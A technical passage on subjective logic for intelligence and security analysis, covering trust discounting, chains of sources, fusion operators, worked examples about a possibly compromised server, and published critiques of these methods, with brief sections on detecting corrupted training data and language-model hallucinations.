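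PaTAS detects corrupted training data well but measures the extent of the corruption poorly. When Ouattara and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the training labels at random, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 94.7 per cent and trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682. At 50 per cent, accuracy was 82.8 per cent and trust was 0.681. Absolute trust values also depend on the threshold that separates small corrections from large ones. On a medical dataset, trust in a network with clean data was 0.88 with one threshold and 0.62 with another. They advise users to measure a healthy network first and watch for relative drops.

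They also compared ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs, using pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is guesswork. A direct check of each input against the statistics of the training data scored 1.000, and the full PaTAS scored 0.975. Without the input check, PaTAS scored 0.896. An evidential network and plain softmax both scored 0.883. When they showed digits to a network trained on clothing, the direct check scored 0.481, which is below chance, and PaTAS scored 0.781. So the trust passed through the layers contributes little to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and is useful for exposing faults in the training.

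### Opinions on what a language model writes

Analysts increasingly receive text from language models and must then judge whether a particular statement has support. Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, builds an opinion on each link between two words in an answer, such as "crew" and "extinguish". The models in the study answer from passages supplied with the question, and a hallucination is a statement that those passages don't support.

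Three kinds of evidence go into each opinion. The first is how confidently the model wrote the words and whether they recur when it answers the same question ten more times. The second is whether the sentence containing the link is consistent with those ten answers. For the third, another model compares each sentence with the source passages and gives probabilities that the source supports it, contradicts it or is neutral. Kaman multiplies the support and contradiction probabilities by ten to get r and s, and counts the neutral probability as no evidence. If support is 0.2, contradiction 0.1 and neutral 0.7, then r is 2, s is 1 and u is 0.4. An ordinary score would be near the middle and would not show that the source hardly mentions the matter.

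Cumulative fusion adds the evidence together. On 1,350 answers from three open models, with about 7 per cent of links hallucinated, the method reached an AUROC of 0.793 without any training. The source comparison alone reached 0.767, and SelfCheckGPT, an established method that compares repeated answers, reached 0.725. A reviewer who checks the riskiest 20 per cent of links would find 60 per cent of the hallucinated ones, against 50 per cent with SelfCheckGPT. But a plain average of the same three scores reached 0.787 and was slightly better than fusion for single words, so subjective logic improved the ranking very little.

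An average can't show what kind of fault a link has. In the comparison with the source, links that contradicted it had a mean uncertainty of 0.44, and invented links had a mean of 0.57. The final uncertainty separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.602 for the single risk figure. A reviewer can settle a contradiction by reading the passage but needs outside sources to check an invention. The opinion preserves this distinction, which comes from the second model's "neutral" verdicts.

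The method's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Their average gap from the observed frequencies was 0.349, compared with 0.011 for a model trained on labelled examples. Kaman blames the base rate, which the method sets at one half although about 93 per cent of links have support, but this can explain little of the gap. The repeated answers always contribute 21 observations, so the final uncertainty never exceeds 2/23, or 0.087, and raising the base rate to 0.93 could add at most 0.04 to any probability. Most of the error must come from the counting. The method treats every repeated answer that leaves a statement out as a full item of evidence against it, so a correct detail that the model mentions once in eleven tries gets ten items of evidence against it. Kaman also notes that two of the three kinds of evidence use the same ten repeated answers, so the method counts some evidence twice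 and the uncertainty is probably too small.

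## Discounting a source by how far it is trusted

Trust discounting accounts for the possibility that a source misleads, which the detector's and the threat feed's opinions about the server do not yet do. The analyst forms an opinion about each source and uses it to weaken what that source reports.

### Trust as an opinion

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, distinguish trust, the belief that a source is reliable, from the decision to depend on the source. An analyst may think a source reliable and still refuse to shut down a server on its word. The belief concerns the proposition "this source's reports on this matter reflect the truth", and the evidence is the source's record.

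Suppose the analyst has recently checked eight of the detector's verdicts and eight of the feed's warnings. The detector was right seven times and wrong once, which with W = 2 gives a trust opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The feed was right five times and wrong three times, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Trust needs its own base rate, separate from the server's 0.1, for how often sources of this kind are reliable. If that rate is 0.5, the projected probability of being reliable is 0.8 for the detector and 0.6 for the feed.

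These eight checks must not be the same alarms that produced the detector's 16 items for and 2 against. Those counts already include the detector's errors on those alarms, so discounting for them would count them twice. Fresh checks test whether the detector still works as well as it did when the security team compiled the record.

### Reliability and credibility

Intelligence services graded sources long before anyone used the grades in calculations. On the Admiralty scale, which NATO uses, an officer gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the content. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives the wording for each grade. B means "usually reliable", with minor doubts and a mostly valid history, and 2 means "probably true", unconfirmed but consistent with other information.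 F and 6 mean the officer has no basis for judging. NATO doctrine tells officers to judge reliability and credibility independently, so they can grade a report B5 if a good source passes on an implausible rumour, or E1 if a known fabricator reports something that others confirm.

Subjective logic has a place for both grades. The letter becomes the trust opinion, and the number becomes the opinion that the analyst discounts. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, offer an example conversion:

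| Letter | Number | Opinion (b, d, u) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.95, 0.05, 0) |
| B | 2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
| C | 3 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| D | 4 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| E | 5 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) |
| F | 6 | (0, 0, 1) |

Discounting multiplies the content's belief and disbelief by the belief in the source, so the (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) values become (0.48, 0.32, 0.2) for a B3 report and (0.57, 0.03, 0.4) for a C1 report.

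The conversion gives every grade except F and 6 zero uncertainty, so a source that was right in 4 reports out of 5 gets the same opinion as one that was right in 400 out of 500. Calculating the opinions from these counts would give the short record an uncertainty of 0.29 and the long one 0.004. Pope and colleagues label grade 4 "unlikely", but NATO uses it for a possible report on which there is no other information. That is close to ignorance, yet the table converts it to (0.4, 0.6, 0), which would raise the probability that the server is compromised from 0.10 to 0.40. A grade of 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the report, so if the analyst then fuses the report with those sources, their evidence counts twice.

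Officers also don't use the scale as doctrine intends. Icard describes a 1968 analysis of 695 ratings from US Army field exercises, in which 87 per cent fell on the diagonal from A1 to F6 and 75 per cent were B2. The B2 reports would all enter the calculation as the same opinion, (0.64, 0.16, 0.2). The scale's words also lack a fixed meaning. In one experiment, officers gave "probable" an average probability of 0.51, with individual answers from 0.10 to 0.99, although another found 90 per cent agreement that "probably" means 0.75.

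Formulas for questionnaires have similar problems. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that compares people's trust in an AI system with how trustworthy the system is, converts seven-point ratings of reliability, predictability, self-confidence and the importance of the task into an opinion. Its formula can't produce a projected probability above 0.7, however much someone trusts the system. It also gives zero uncertainty to anyone who reports full self-confidence and rates reliability and predictability alike. These flaws have a limited effect because the testbed multiplies this opinion by about 0.16 before fusing it with one drawn from the person's behaviour. An analyst with access to a source's record would do better to count its past successes and failures than to use a questionnaire.

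### The two discounting rules

Let the source's opinion be (b, d, u, a) and let t be the weight that the analyst gives to the source. Both rules then have the same form:

b′ = t·b

d′ = t·d

u′ = 1 − t·(b + d)

Any belief and disbelief that the rule removes becomes uncertainty, and the base rate a is unchanged. In the earlier rule, t is the analyst's belief in the source, while in the later one it is the projected probability that the source is reliable, which also includes part of the analyst's uncertainty about the source.

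| | Opinion | P (server base rate 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, undiscounted | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 |
| Detector, earlier rule (t = 0.7) | (0.56, 0.07, 0.37) | 0.60 |
| Detector, later rule (t = 0.8) | (0.64, 0.08, 0.28) | 0.67 |
| Feed, undiscounted | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.64 |
| Feed, earlier rule (t = 0.5) | (0.30, 0, 0.70) | 0.37 |
| Feed, later rule (t = 0.6) | (0.36, 0, 0.64) | 0.42 |

The discount is larger than it looks. Converting the detector's discounted opinion back into evidence under the later rule gives 4.6 items for and 0.6 against, so 18 items have shrunk to about 5. Even with unlimited evidence, a source's discounted uncertainty can't fall below 1 − t, so the source can never count for more than W·t/(1 − t) items, which is 8 for the detector and 3 for the feed.

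Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that discounting has no natural meaning in terms of evidence. Discounting also gives a source more weight when it splits the same evidence between two reports, because the result depends on whether the analyst discounts before or after fusing. They propose scaling the evidence instead. Scaling the detector's items by 0.8 changes the 16 and 2 to 12.8 and 1.6 and gives the opinion (0.78, 0.10, 0.12), which has much less uncertainty than the result of either of Jøsang's rules.

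The right choice depends on how the source might fail. If a detector misreads one item in five at random, the other items keep their value and scaling makes sense. But if there is one chance in five that the whole report is worthless, because someone has tampered with the detector or the feed has mixed up two attackers, more evidence inside the report can't remove that chance, so the ceiling is correct. Scaling has no ceiling, so a source trusted at only 0.1 could outweigh every other source by sending a thousand items. Security work has to allow for tampering, which favours Jøsang's form.

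The choice between Jøsang's own two rules matters most for sources without a track record. Jøsang and colleagues imagine a stranger who arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person he meets to recommend a good car mechanic. His trust in that person is vacuous, with a base rate near 1. The earlier rule discards the advice entirely, just as it would discard advice from a known liar. The later rule accepts it almost whole, which seems sensible in an honest town but leaves the stranger nearly certain about the mechanic on the word of someone he knows nothing about. Jøsang and colleagues call the earlier rule safe and conservative. They consider the later one more intuitive in some situations but say it needs to be used with care.

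In *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015) adopt the later rule and add a way to lower trust in sources that contradict each other. They also concede that no benchmark exists for validating discounting models, because people pass on trust in idiosyncratic ways.

### Chains of sources

Much intelligence is second- or third-hand. Suppose the feed copied its warning from a partner company. The analyst then needs both of the kinds of trust that Škorić and colleagues describe, referral trust in the feed as a judge of other sources and functional trust in the partner as a judge of attackers. The feed's five correct warnings out of eight are weak evidence that it picks its partners well.

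Under the earlier rule, the beliefs along the chain multiply. If an opinion passes through three people, each of whom trusts the one before with (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the last listener keeps about a third of the original belief. The later rule is dangerous if the analyst applies it link by link. If the analyst wholly distrusts a middleman who vouches for a third party, the discounted trust in the third party is vacuous, and with a trust base rate of 0.99 it projects to 0.99. The analyst then accepts nearly all of a report that came only through the distrusted middleman. It is safer to multiply the projected probabilities of all the links, so that one wholly distrusted link makes the product zero. If the analyst trusts the feed's choice of partners at 0.6 and the partner at 0.8, t is 0.48 and a partner's belief of 0.6 falls to 0.29.

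Reports that arrive through different chains can also have the same origin. Jøsang and colleagues give an example with seven people, in which one person's opinion, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), reaches the seventh both directly and through everybody else. Everyone's trust in everyone else is also (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Discounting the direct report alone gives the seventh person (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). If that person combines the reports from every route as if they were independent, the result is (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), which is more certain than the opinion of the only person who had any evidence. They call this mass hysteria. Discounting doesn't prevent it, so somebody has to trace the reports to their origin, which Pope and colleagues describe as very difficult and sometimes impossible.

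### Why a liar's report becomes ignorance

Suppose the analyst heavily distrusts a source, with a trust opinion of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the source gives an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that the server is compromised. The earlier rule gives (0.08, 0.01, 0.91). The report has almost no effect, so the analyst is left near the base rate.

Distrust can also mean expecting the source to say the opposite of what it believes. Jøsang and colleagues' rule for this case multiplies the analyst's disbelief in the source by the source's disbelief in the proposition and adds the product to the analyst's belief in the proposition. It turns the same report into (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), fairly strong evidence that the server is safe. They would use the rule only where such a reversal is plausible, and they doubt that it is meaningful over longer chains.

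Most liars do not lie consistently enough for an analyst to learn the truth by reversing their reports. A fabricator who invents reports for money will sometimes be right by chance, and an adversary who knows that the analyst reverses his reports can tell the truth. Distrust usually means that the report has no dependable connection with the facts, so the analyst should draw no conclusion from it.

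### Trust that depends on context

A source's record also applies only to the circumstances in which the source earned it. Pope and colleagues give the example of a mafia hitman turned informer, who may be very reliable on some subjects, less so on others and worthless on anything that might implicate a member of his family. Keeping a separate record for each subject soon leaves little evidence in each. If only two of the detector's eight verdicts concerned database servers and both were right, trust in its verdicts on database servers is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

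*Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) supplements an opinion about how far a source is trusted with a second opinion about whether that trust holds in the present context. Its example is a military sensor with a history of failures. If engineers have just serviced the sensor, the analyst can use its historical trust unchanged. If its failures usually follow sandstorms and there has just been one, the analyst has strong grounds to think its data is wrong. If it is in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy may or may not be deceiving it, and the analyst has no idea how far its historical trust still applies.

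None of the eleven existing operators that they examined handled all these cases, so they devised a geometric one. A simpler formula, which an anonymous referee suggested to them, also meets their requirements. With trust (b_T, d_T, u_T) and context opinion (b_C, d_C, u_C), it is:

b = b_C·b_T

d = b_C·d_T + d_C

u = b_C·u_T + u_C

Suppose the vendor updated the detector last week, and the analyst's opinion that its record still applies is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Trust in the detector changes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.35, 0.15, 0.5), and the projected probability of that trust falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The later rule then gives (0.48, 0.06, 0.46) for the server. Setting the context opinion is the hard part, and Cerutti and colleagues leave it for future work.

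### Learning trust when the truth is seen only in part

An analyst can count a source's right and wrong reports only after finding out which were right, and often nobody finds out. Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Observable Update for Subjective Logic and Its Application for Trust Estimation*, give the example of a city that wants to know where its criminals live. Police record where every crime happens but catch only some of the offenders. The location of a crime is still a clue to where the offender lives, because offenders may avoid their own streets, where people would recognise them, but not want to travel far.

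Their method updates the opinion by how likely the clue would be if each possible answer were true. The detector's record of 7 right and 1 wrong corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2. Suppose the detector gives a new verdict, and an incomplete investigation finds a clue that is three times as likely if the verdict is right as if it is wrong. The chance that the verdict is right is then 3 × 8 / (3 × 8 + 1 × 2), or 0.92. The updated distribution is a mixture, 92 per cent a Beta with parameters 9 and 2 and 8 per cent a Beta with parameters 8 and 3. To get back to an opinion, the analyst replaces the mixture with the single Beta that has the same mean and variance. Its parameters are about 8.53 and 1.99, so the clue added about half an item of evidence.

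A clue that is equally likely whether the detector was right or wrong changes nothing. A clue that is three times as likely if the detector was wrong lowers the total evidence from 8 items to about 7.6, because it casts doubt on a good record without establishing whether the detector was wrong. Simple counting can never raise uncertainty in this way.

Kaplan and colleagues get the likelihoods for trust by comparing a source's opinion with the analyst's opinion on the same proposition. Earlier systems used cruder comparisons. One discarded opinions that differed from the majority's, which fails when liars are the majority, and another counted how often a source agreed with the user's observations. Any method based on agreement has a weakness in intelligence work, because a source gains trust by repeating what the analyst already thinks, whether or not that is true.

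### Testing the discounting rules

Simulation can supply the missing benchmark, because the experimenter decides how honest each source is. In *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) built networks of 50 software agents and gave each a random probability of telling the truth. The chance that one agent could contact another ranged from 5 to 25 per cent. Each agent first formed trust opinions of its contacts by asking them, between 2 and 29 times, a question with a known answer. One agent then explored the network by asking its contacts for their opinions of agents it could not contact. A contact that lied returned a random opinion. There were 12,500 explorations.

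They compared Jøsang's earlier rule, followed by cumulative fusion, with four new discounting rules, each followed by a new fusion rule that averages opinions weighted by trust. They measured the error in projected probability and also the geometric distance between the explorer's opinion and the ideal one, (p, 1 − p, 0), where p is the agent's true honesty. The figures are medians, and lower is better:

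| New rule | Error in probability: new | Jøsang's | Geometric distance: new | Jøsang's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, widest range | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| Referee's simple formula | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.454 | 0.608 |
| Geometric, second version | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Geometric, third version | 0.163 | 0.145 | 0.607 | 0.593 |

Cerutti and colleagues report that the best new rule beat Jøsang's by about 5 per cent on probability and 56 per cent on geometric distance, using a statistic based on ranked wins and losses. The median error fell by 2 per cent and the median distance by 29 per cent.

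The larger gain is hard to interpret. The ideal opinion has no uncertainty, so the geometric measure penalises an explorer for expressing any. For an agent that tells the truth half the time, a vacuous opinion projects to the right probability but is as far from the ideal as an opinion can be. The study also introduced the new discounting rules together with a new fusion rule, so it can't separate their effects.

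A further, conceptual objection is that Cerutti and colleagues bring back the reversal that Jøsang's rules avoid. They require the analyst's opinion of a proposition to equal the analyst's trust in the source when the source is certain of the proposition. If a complete liar is certain that the server is compromised, the analyst must then be certain that it is not.

The choice of rule made little difference to the probability, which the analyst needs for a decision. Jøsang's operators did relatively better in sparse networks, and an analyst with a detector and one feed has a very sparse network. The study did not test the later rule, or liars who choose when to lie.

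### How adversaries exploit earned trust

The main problem in intelligence is a source that chooses when to lie. An adversary can build a record by feeding an analyst true reports of little value, then send one false report when it matters. After 50 correct reports, projected trust is 0.98 with a base rate of 0.5, so the false report is barely discounted. Once the analyst discovers the lie, trust falls only to 0.96. Counting treats the lie as one error in 51 reports, whereas *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes how people build trust gradually and can lose it quickly.

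Pope and colleagues recommend letting trust decay with time, so that an old record drifts back towards the base rate. In the market simulations they cite, reputation systems encouraged honest trading when they gave recent behaviour more weight, and dishonest trading when they kept no history or never discounted old behaviour. Suppose a source sends one correct report a week and each report loses half its weight every ten weeks. Its record levels off at the equivalent of about 15 full-weight reports, and its trust at 0.94. One lie then lowers its trust to 0.88, a fall three times as large as without decay, but the lie itself is still received with a trust of 0.94. Decay limits how much trust an adversary can build up, and it also reduces trust in honest sources that report rarely.

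Keeping separate records by subject helps more, because an adversary must then reveal true information about the subject he plans to lie about. Pope and colleagues also suggest comparing the source's report with many minor indicators that would be hard to fake, since a planned deception tends to supply strong evidence but neglect minor indicators.

For the server, the adversary is the intruder, who may have studied the detector. Eight checks on ordinary intrusions are poor evidence about such an intruder, and the case resembles that of the sensor in enemy territory. If the analyst therefore resets trust in the detector to vacuous, the earlier discounting rule discards the detector's opinion and leaves the probability of compromise at 0.10. The later rule still gives the opinion half its weight, because the trust base rate is 0.5, and the probability is 0.455. That base rate is too high for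 a source that an opponent has had the chance to influence, so an analyst who uses the later rule should lower it before discounting.

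## Combining opinions from several sources

After discounting, the analyst has two opinions about the same server. Under the later discounting rule, the detector's is (0.64, 0.08, 0.28) and the threat feed's is (0.36, 0, 0.64), with projected probabilities of 0.67 and 0.42. Fusion combines them into one opinion. Subjective logic has several fusion operators, and the right one depends on how the sources are related, especially on whether they saw the same evidence.

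### Adding evidence and averaging it

Cumulative fusion is for sources whose evidence is independent. For two sources it gives

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

These formulas add up the evidence counts. Each source's evidence for the proposition is r = W·b/u, so the two together have W(b₁/u₁ + b₂/u₂), and the evidence against adds up in the same way. Substituting these totals into b = r/(r + s + W) and multiplying the top and bottom by u₁u₂/W gives a numerator of b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ and a denominator of (b₁ + d₁)u₂ + (b₂ + d₂)u₁ + u₁u₂. The denominator equals u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ because b + d = 1 − u for each source. W cancels out, so the rule is the same for any W, as Škorić and colleagues prove, as long as both sources use the same value.

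In the server example, the detector's discounted opinion is equivalent to 4.57 items of evidence for compromise and 0.57 against, and the feed's is equivalent to 1.13 for and none against. Adding these gives 5.70 for and 0.57 against, so the combined opinion is (0.689, 0.069, 0.242), with a projected probability of 0.713.

Averaging fusion is for sources that rest on the same evidence. It takes the mean of the counts instead of the sum:

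b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Jøsang and colleagues use the example of a jury. The jurors all heard the same evidence, so adding more of their opinions doesn't make the verdict more certain. Averaging two identical opinions returns the same opinion. For the server, averaging gives (0.555, 0.056, 0.390) and a probability of 0.594.

Suppose the security team isolates a server when the probability of compromise passes 0.65. Cumulative fusion would then lead to isolation and averaging fusion would not, so the analyst has to find out where the feed's warning came from. If the feed's compilers and the detector both worked from the same traffic log, averaging fusion is appropriate because their opinions rest on the same evidence. Cumulative fusion would wrongly put the probability above the threshold.

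If the feed merely repeated the detector's alert, neither operator is right, because cumulative fusion counts the alert twice and averaging dilutes the original with a weakened copy. The analyst should drop the feed and keep the detector's 0.67, which is just over the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the double counting alone would have caused the isolation. If only two of the feed's three items came from the detector, the analyst can remove those two, discount the remaining item and fuse cumulatively, which gives 0.69.

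Independence is therefore a property of the evidence, not of the sources. One sensor can supply independent evidence at different times, and two companies can publish the same observation. Škorić and colleagues call two observations independent if knowing one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. This definition makes sense if it applies once the truth about the server is fixed. For example, given that the server is compromised, one detector's alarm should not make the other's more likely. Without that condition, the definition would exclude any two useful detectors, because both are more likely to raise an alarm when there is an intruder.

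### Weighted, constraint, and consensus-and-compromise fusion

Weighted fusion also averages evidence, but it first weights each source by its certainty, 1 − u. The detector's weight is 0.72 and the feed's is 0.36, so the detector counts twice as much. The weighting matters most when some sources have no evidence. Averaging the detector's opinion with a vacuous one lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.54, while weighted fusion leaves it at 0.67. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, recommend weighted fusion for a large group of specialised sources that are each certain only in particular situations. Because each source's weight depends on its own stated certainty, an overconfident source has too much influence.

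Constraint fusion extends Dempster's rule, from Dempster–Shafer theory, to cover base rates. It multiplies the sources' masses. A product of belief and belief, or of belief and uncertainty, counts as belief. A product of one source's belief and the other's disbelief is contradictory, so the rule discards it and scales up the rest to sum to 1. This suits sources that set conditions that must all hold, such as two people choosing a film that neither has ruled out.

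Consensus-and-compromise fusion first keeps the belief that all the sources share, which for each answer is the smallest belief any of them holds. It then weights the rest of each source's belief by the other sources' uncertainty. Where these leftover beliefs contradict each other, it assigns their product to "one or the other" instead of discarding it. Finally, it scales these compromise beliefs so that everything adds up to 1. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest it for doctors with different specialisms who propose different causes for an illness. The fused opinion is then that the cause is one of those proposed, with no indication of which is likelier. For a yes/no question, "compromised or not compromised" covers every possible answer, so the belief assigned to it becomes uncertainty.

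The table applies the five operators to the server, and to a pair of directly opposed opinions, (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2).

| Operator | Server: opinion | Server: P | Opposed opinions: result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | (0.689, 0.069, 0.242) | 0.713 | (0.44, 0.44, 0.11) |
| Averaging | (0.555, 0.056, 0.390) | 0.594 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) |
| Weighted | (0.590, 0.066, 0.345) | 0.624 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) |
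| Constraint | (0.763, 0.053, 0.185) | 0.781 | (0.44, 0.44, 0.11) |
| Consensus and compromise | (0.718, 0.102, 0.179) | 0.736 | (0.16, 0.16, 0.68) |

The five probabilities for the server range from 0.59 to 0.78, a wider range than Jøsang's two discounting rules produced for the detector. An analyst who picks an operator after seeing the results can therefore justify either decision about the server. It is safer to determine how the sources are related first.

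### More than two sources

Cumulative fusion gives the same result whatever order the analyst combines the sources in, but averaging and weighted fusion don't. Van der Heijden and colleagues use three opinions with a base rate of 0.5: (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Averaging all three correctly gives a probability of 0.67. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.72, while starting with the last two and then including the first gives 0.63, because the source added last gets half the total weight. Averaging all the evidence counts in one step avoids this problem, and van der Heijden and colleagues supply one-step versions of weighted, constraint and consensus-and-compromise fusion.

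They also corrected the existing formulas for cumulative and averaging fusion of many sources, which divided by zero when at least two sources had zero uncertainty and another did not. If any source has zero uncertainty (u = 0), the corrected formulas discard every source with nonzero uncertainty. Copying a classifier's score into an opinion with u = 0 would therefore cause them to discard every source that had reported any uncertainty.

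Cumulative fusion also has an "epistemic" version for one-off events, such as whether a given server is compromised. After adding the evidence, the analyst converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty without changing the projected probability. The server's fused opinion becomes (0.681, 0, 0.319), and P is still 0.713. Van der Heijden and colleagues advise converting only after fusing all the sources, because the converted opinion represents 4.3 items of evidence instead of 6.3, and a source added later would get too much weight. The conversion also removes all the disbelief, so the opinion no longer shows that the evidence was mixed.

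If the sources use different base rates, the operators combine those too, usually as an average weighted by certainty. Equal base rates should come out unchanged, which is a useful test of any software. The cumulative fusion formula printed in *Reasoning with Streamed Uncertain Information from Unreliable Sources* (Arunkumar, Sensoy and colleagues, 2015) fails this test. It divides by the wrong quantity, so it would turn the server's two base rates of 0.1 into 0.076.

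### Whether to discount or fuse first

The order in which an analyst discounts and fuses reports can change the result. Suppose one source sends two independent reports on the server, each with the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), and the analyst trusts the source at 0.5. Discounting each report first gives (0.4, 0, 0.6), equivalent to 1.33 items of evidence, and cumulative fusion of the two then gives a belief of 0.571. If the analyst fuses the reports first, their combined 16 items of evidence give a belief of 0.889, which discounting reduces to 0.444.

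Škorić and colleagues give a similar example in which Bob experiments with chocolate on Monday and Tuesday and tells Alice what he thinks of its medicinal value. Alice's belief is 0.314 if she discounts his two opinions separately and 0.227 if she discounts their combination. They trace the difference to the way that discounting mixes evidence about the source with evidence from the source. Suppose the source has been right seven times and never wrong, and sends a report with unlimited evidence. Under the earlier discounting rule, the discounted report is worth exactly seven items, the size of the source's own record. Two such reports, discounted separately and then fused, are worth 14, so the seven past successes have counted twice. (Škorić and colleagues put the surviving evidence at a quarter of the record, because of a slip in their algebra.)

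The standard approach in subjective logic is to use each trust opinion only once, which means fusing everything from a source before discounting it. This works for simple arrangements of sources, but Škorić and colleagues point out that some networks can't be written that way, such as those where two chains of sources are linked or where sources vouch for each other in a loop. The usual advice is then to delete a link, which throws away information.

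Their alternative, evidence-based subjective logic, scales the evidence instead. With a trust factor g between 0 and 1, an opinion (b, d, u) becomes

(g·b, g·d, u) / (g·(b + d) + u)

Scaling two counts before adding them gives the same total as scaling their sum, so the order no longer matters. With g = 0.5, the two reports give a belief of 0.8 either way. Trust only scales evidence and adds none, so using the same trust opinion along several routes doesn't count it twice. When trust links form a loop, the method recalculates every opinion until the values settle, which they did in experiments on real data.

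But if an intruder may have taken over a source, scaling puts no upper limit on the belief its reports can produce, and discounting before fusing raises the limit with every report. With ten such reports instead of two, belief reaches 0.87 if they are discounted first and 0.95 under evidence-based subjective logic, but stays below 0.5 if they are fused first. An adversary could exploit either of the first two methods by splitting one message into many. In security work, the analyst should therefore group reports by source, fuse each group, and discount the result once.

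### Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule

The best-known objection to combining beliefs by multiplication comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who discussed it in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies the doctors' beliefs, discards every combination in which they contradict each other, and scales what remains up to 1. Only the tumour remains, with a product of 0.0001, so the rule makes it certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

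Defenders of the rule reply that this conclusion follows from the premises. If both doctors are completely reliable, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour remains. They argue that the mistake is to treat two fallible doctors as infallible, and that allowing for a little doubt corrects it. If each doctor moves 0.01 from the main diagnosis to uncertainty, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumour 0.015.

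That reply defends the mathematics, but it also shows how fragile the rule is when sources understate their uncertainty, as machine-learning models often do. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, object that the rule cannot manage conflict and can give one source "dictatorial power". Suppose one source is certain that an intruder belongs to hacking group A or B, and puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on "A or B". Another puts 0.9 on group C and leaves 0.1 uncertain. Dempster's rule ignores the second source and returns the first source's opinion unchanged.

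Jøsang keeps Dempster's rule in subjective logic only as the constraint operator. The other operators give more sensible results in Zadeh's example of the two doctors. Averaging and cumulative fusion both give 0.495 to meningitis, 0.495 to concussion and 0.01 to the tumour. The two methods agree because neither doctor expresses any uncertainty. Consensus-and-compromise fusion gives 0.99 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.01 to the tumour, which is probably closest to what a sensible colleague would conclude.

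### The dispute over cumulative fusion

Replacing Dempster's rule did not satisfy its critics. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) examined cumulative fusion in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* and concluded that they could not recommend subjective logic for combining information.

Their main objection is that cumulative fusion's formula for belief has no b₁b₂ term. They argue that this product represents agreement between two sources that both believe a proposition, so it should count towards the fused belief. They call it "totally illogical" to omit this product just as the formula omits the contradictory product b₁d₂.

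The objection assumes that beliefs combine by multiplication. On one reading of Dempster's rule, a belief of 0.8 is the chance that a source's testimony proves the point. Two independent sources both fail to prove it with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, so the combined belief is 0.96. Cumulative fusion treats the same belief, with an uncertainty of 0.2, as eight observations in favour and none against. Fusing two such opinions gives sixteen observations and a belief of 0.889, so agreement still raises belief, but by adding observations. The formula is therefore sound when the opinions summarise observations of the same kind. The objection is stronger when they don't. A colleague's hunch and a detector's alarm record, for example, are not samples from one process, so adding them is a modelling choice.

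Dezert and colleagues also found that Jøsang's publications link opinions to Beta distributions in three incompatible ways. For the detector's original opinion, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the 1997 version implies eight items of evidence for compromise and one against, while the version used here implies 16 and 2. Van der Heijden and colleagues reply that the 2016 book settles on a single mapping, but say the criticisms deserve serious consideration. The 1997 version and the one used here give the same fused opinion, since W cancels out, but the widths of their Beta distributions differ, as do any error bars drawn from them.

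Critics also object to combining opinions that have different base rates. When base rates were defined only as a ratio of possible states, two sources with different base rates disagreed about what those states were, so fusing their opinions made no sense. The criticism doesn't apply to base rates taken from past frequency, because two analysts can reasonably differ on those. The analysts should still try to agree on a base rate before fusing their opinions.

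Researchers also disagree about how to reduce an opinion on several answers to a yes/no opinion on one of them before fusion. In an example with three answers, the simplest method gives an uncertainty of 0.50, Jøsang's gives 0.45, and an information-theoretic method proposed by Dezert and colleagues gives 0.28. The choice of method strongly affects how much evidence cumulative fusion then attributes to the source. Dezert and colleagues consider their method better justified but concede that its practical value remains to be shown.

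### Telling ignorance from contradiction

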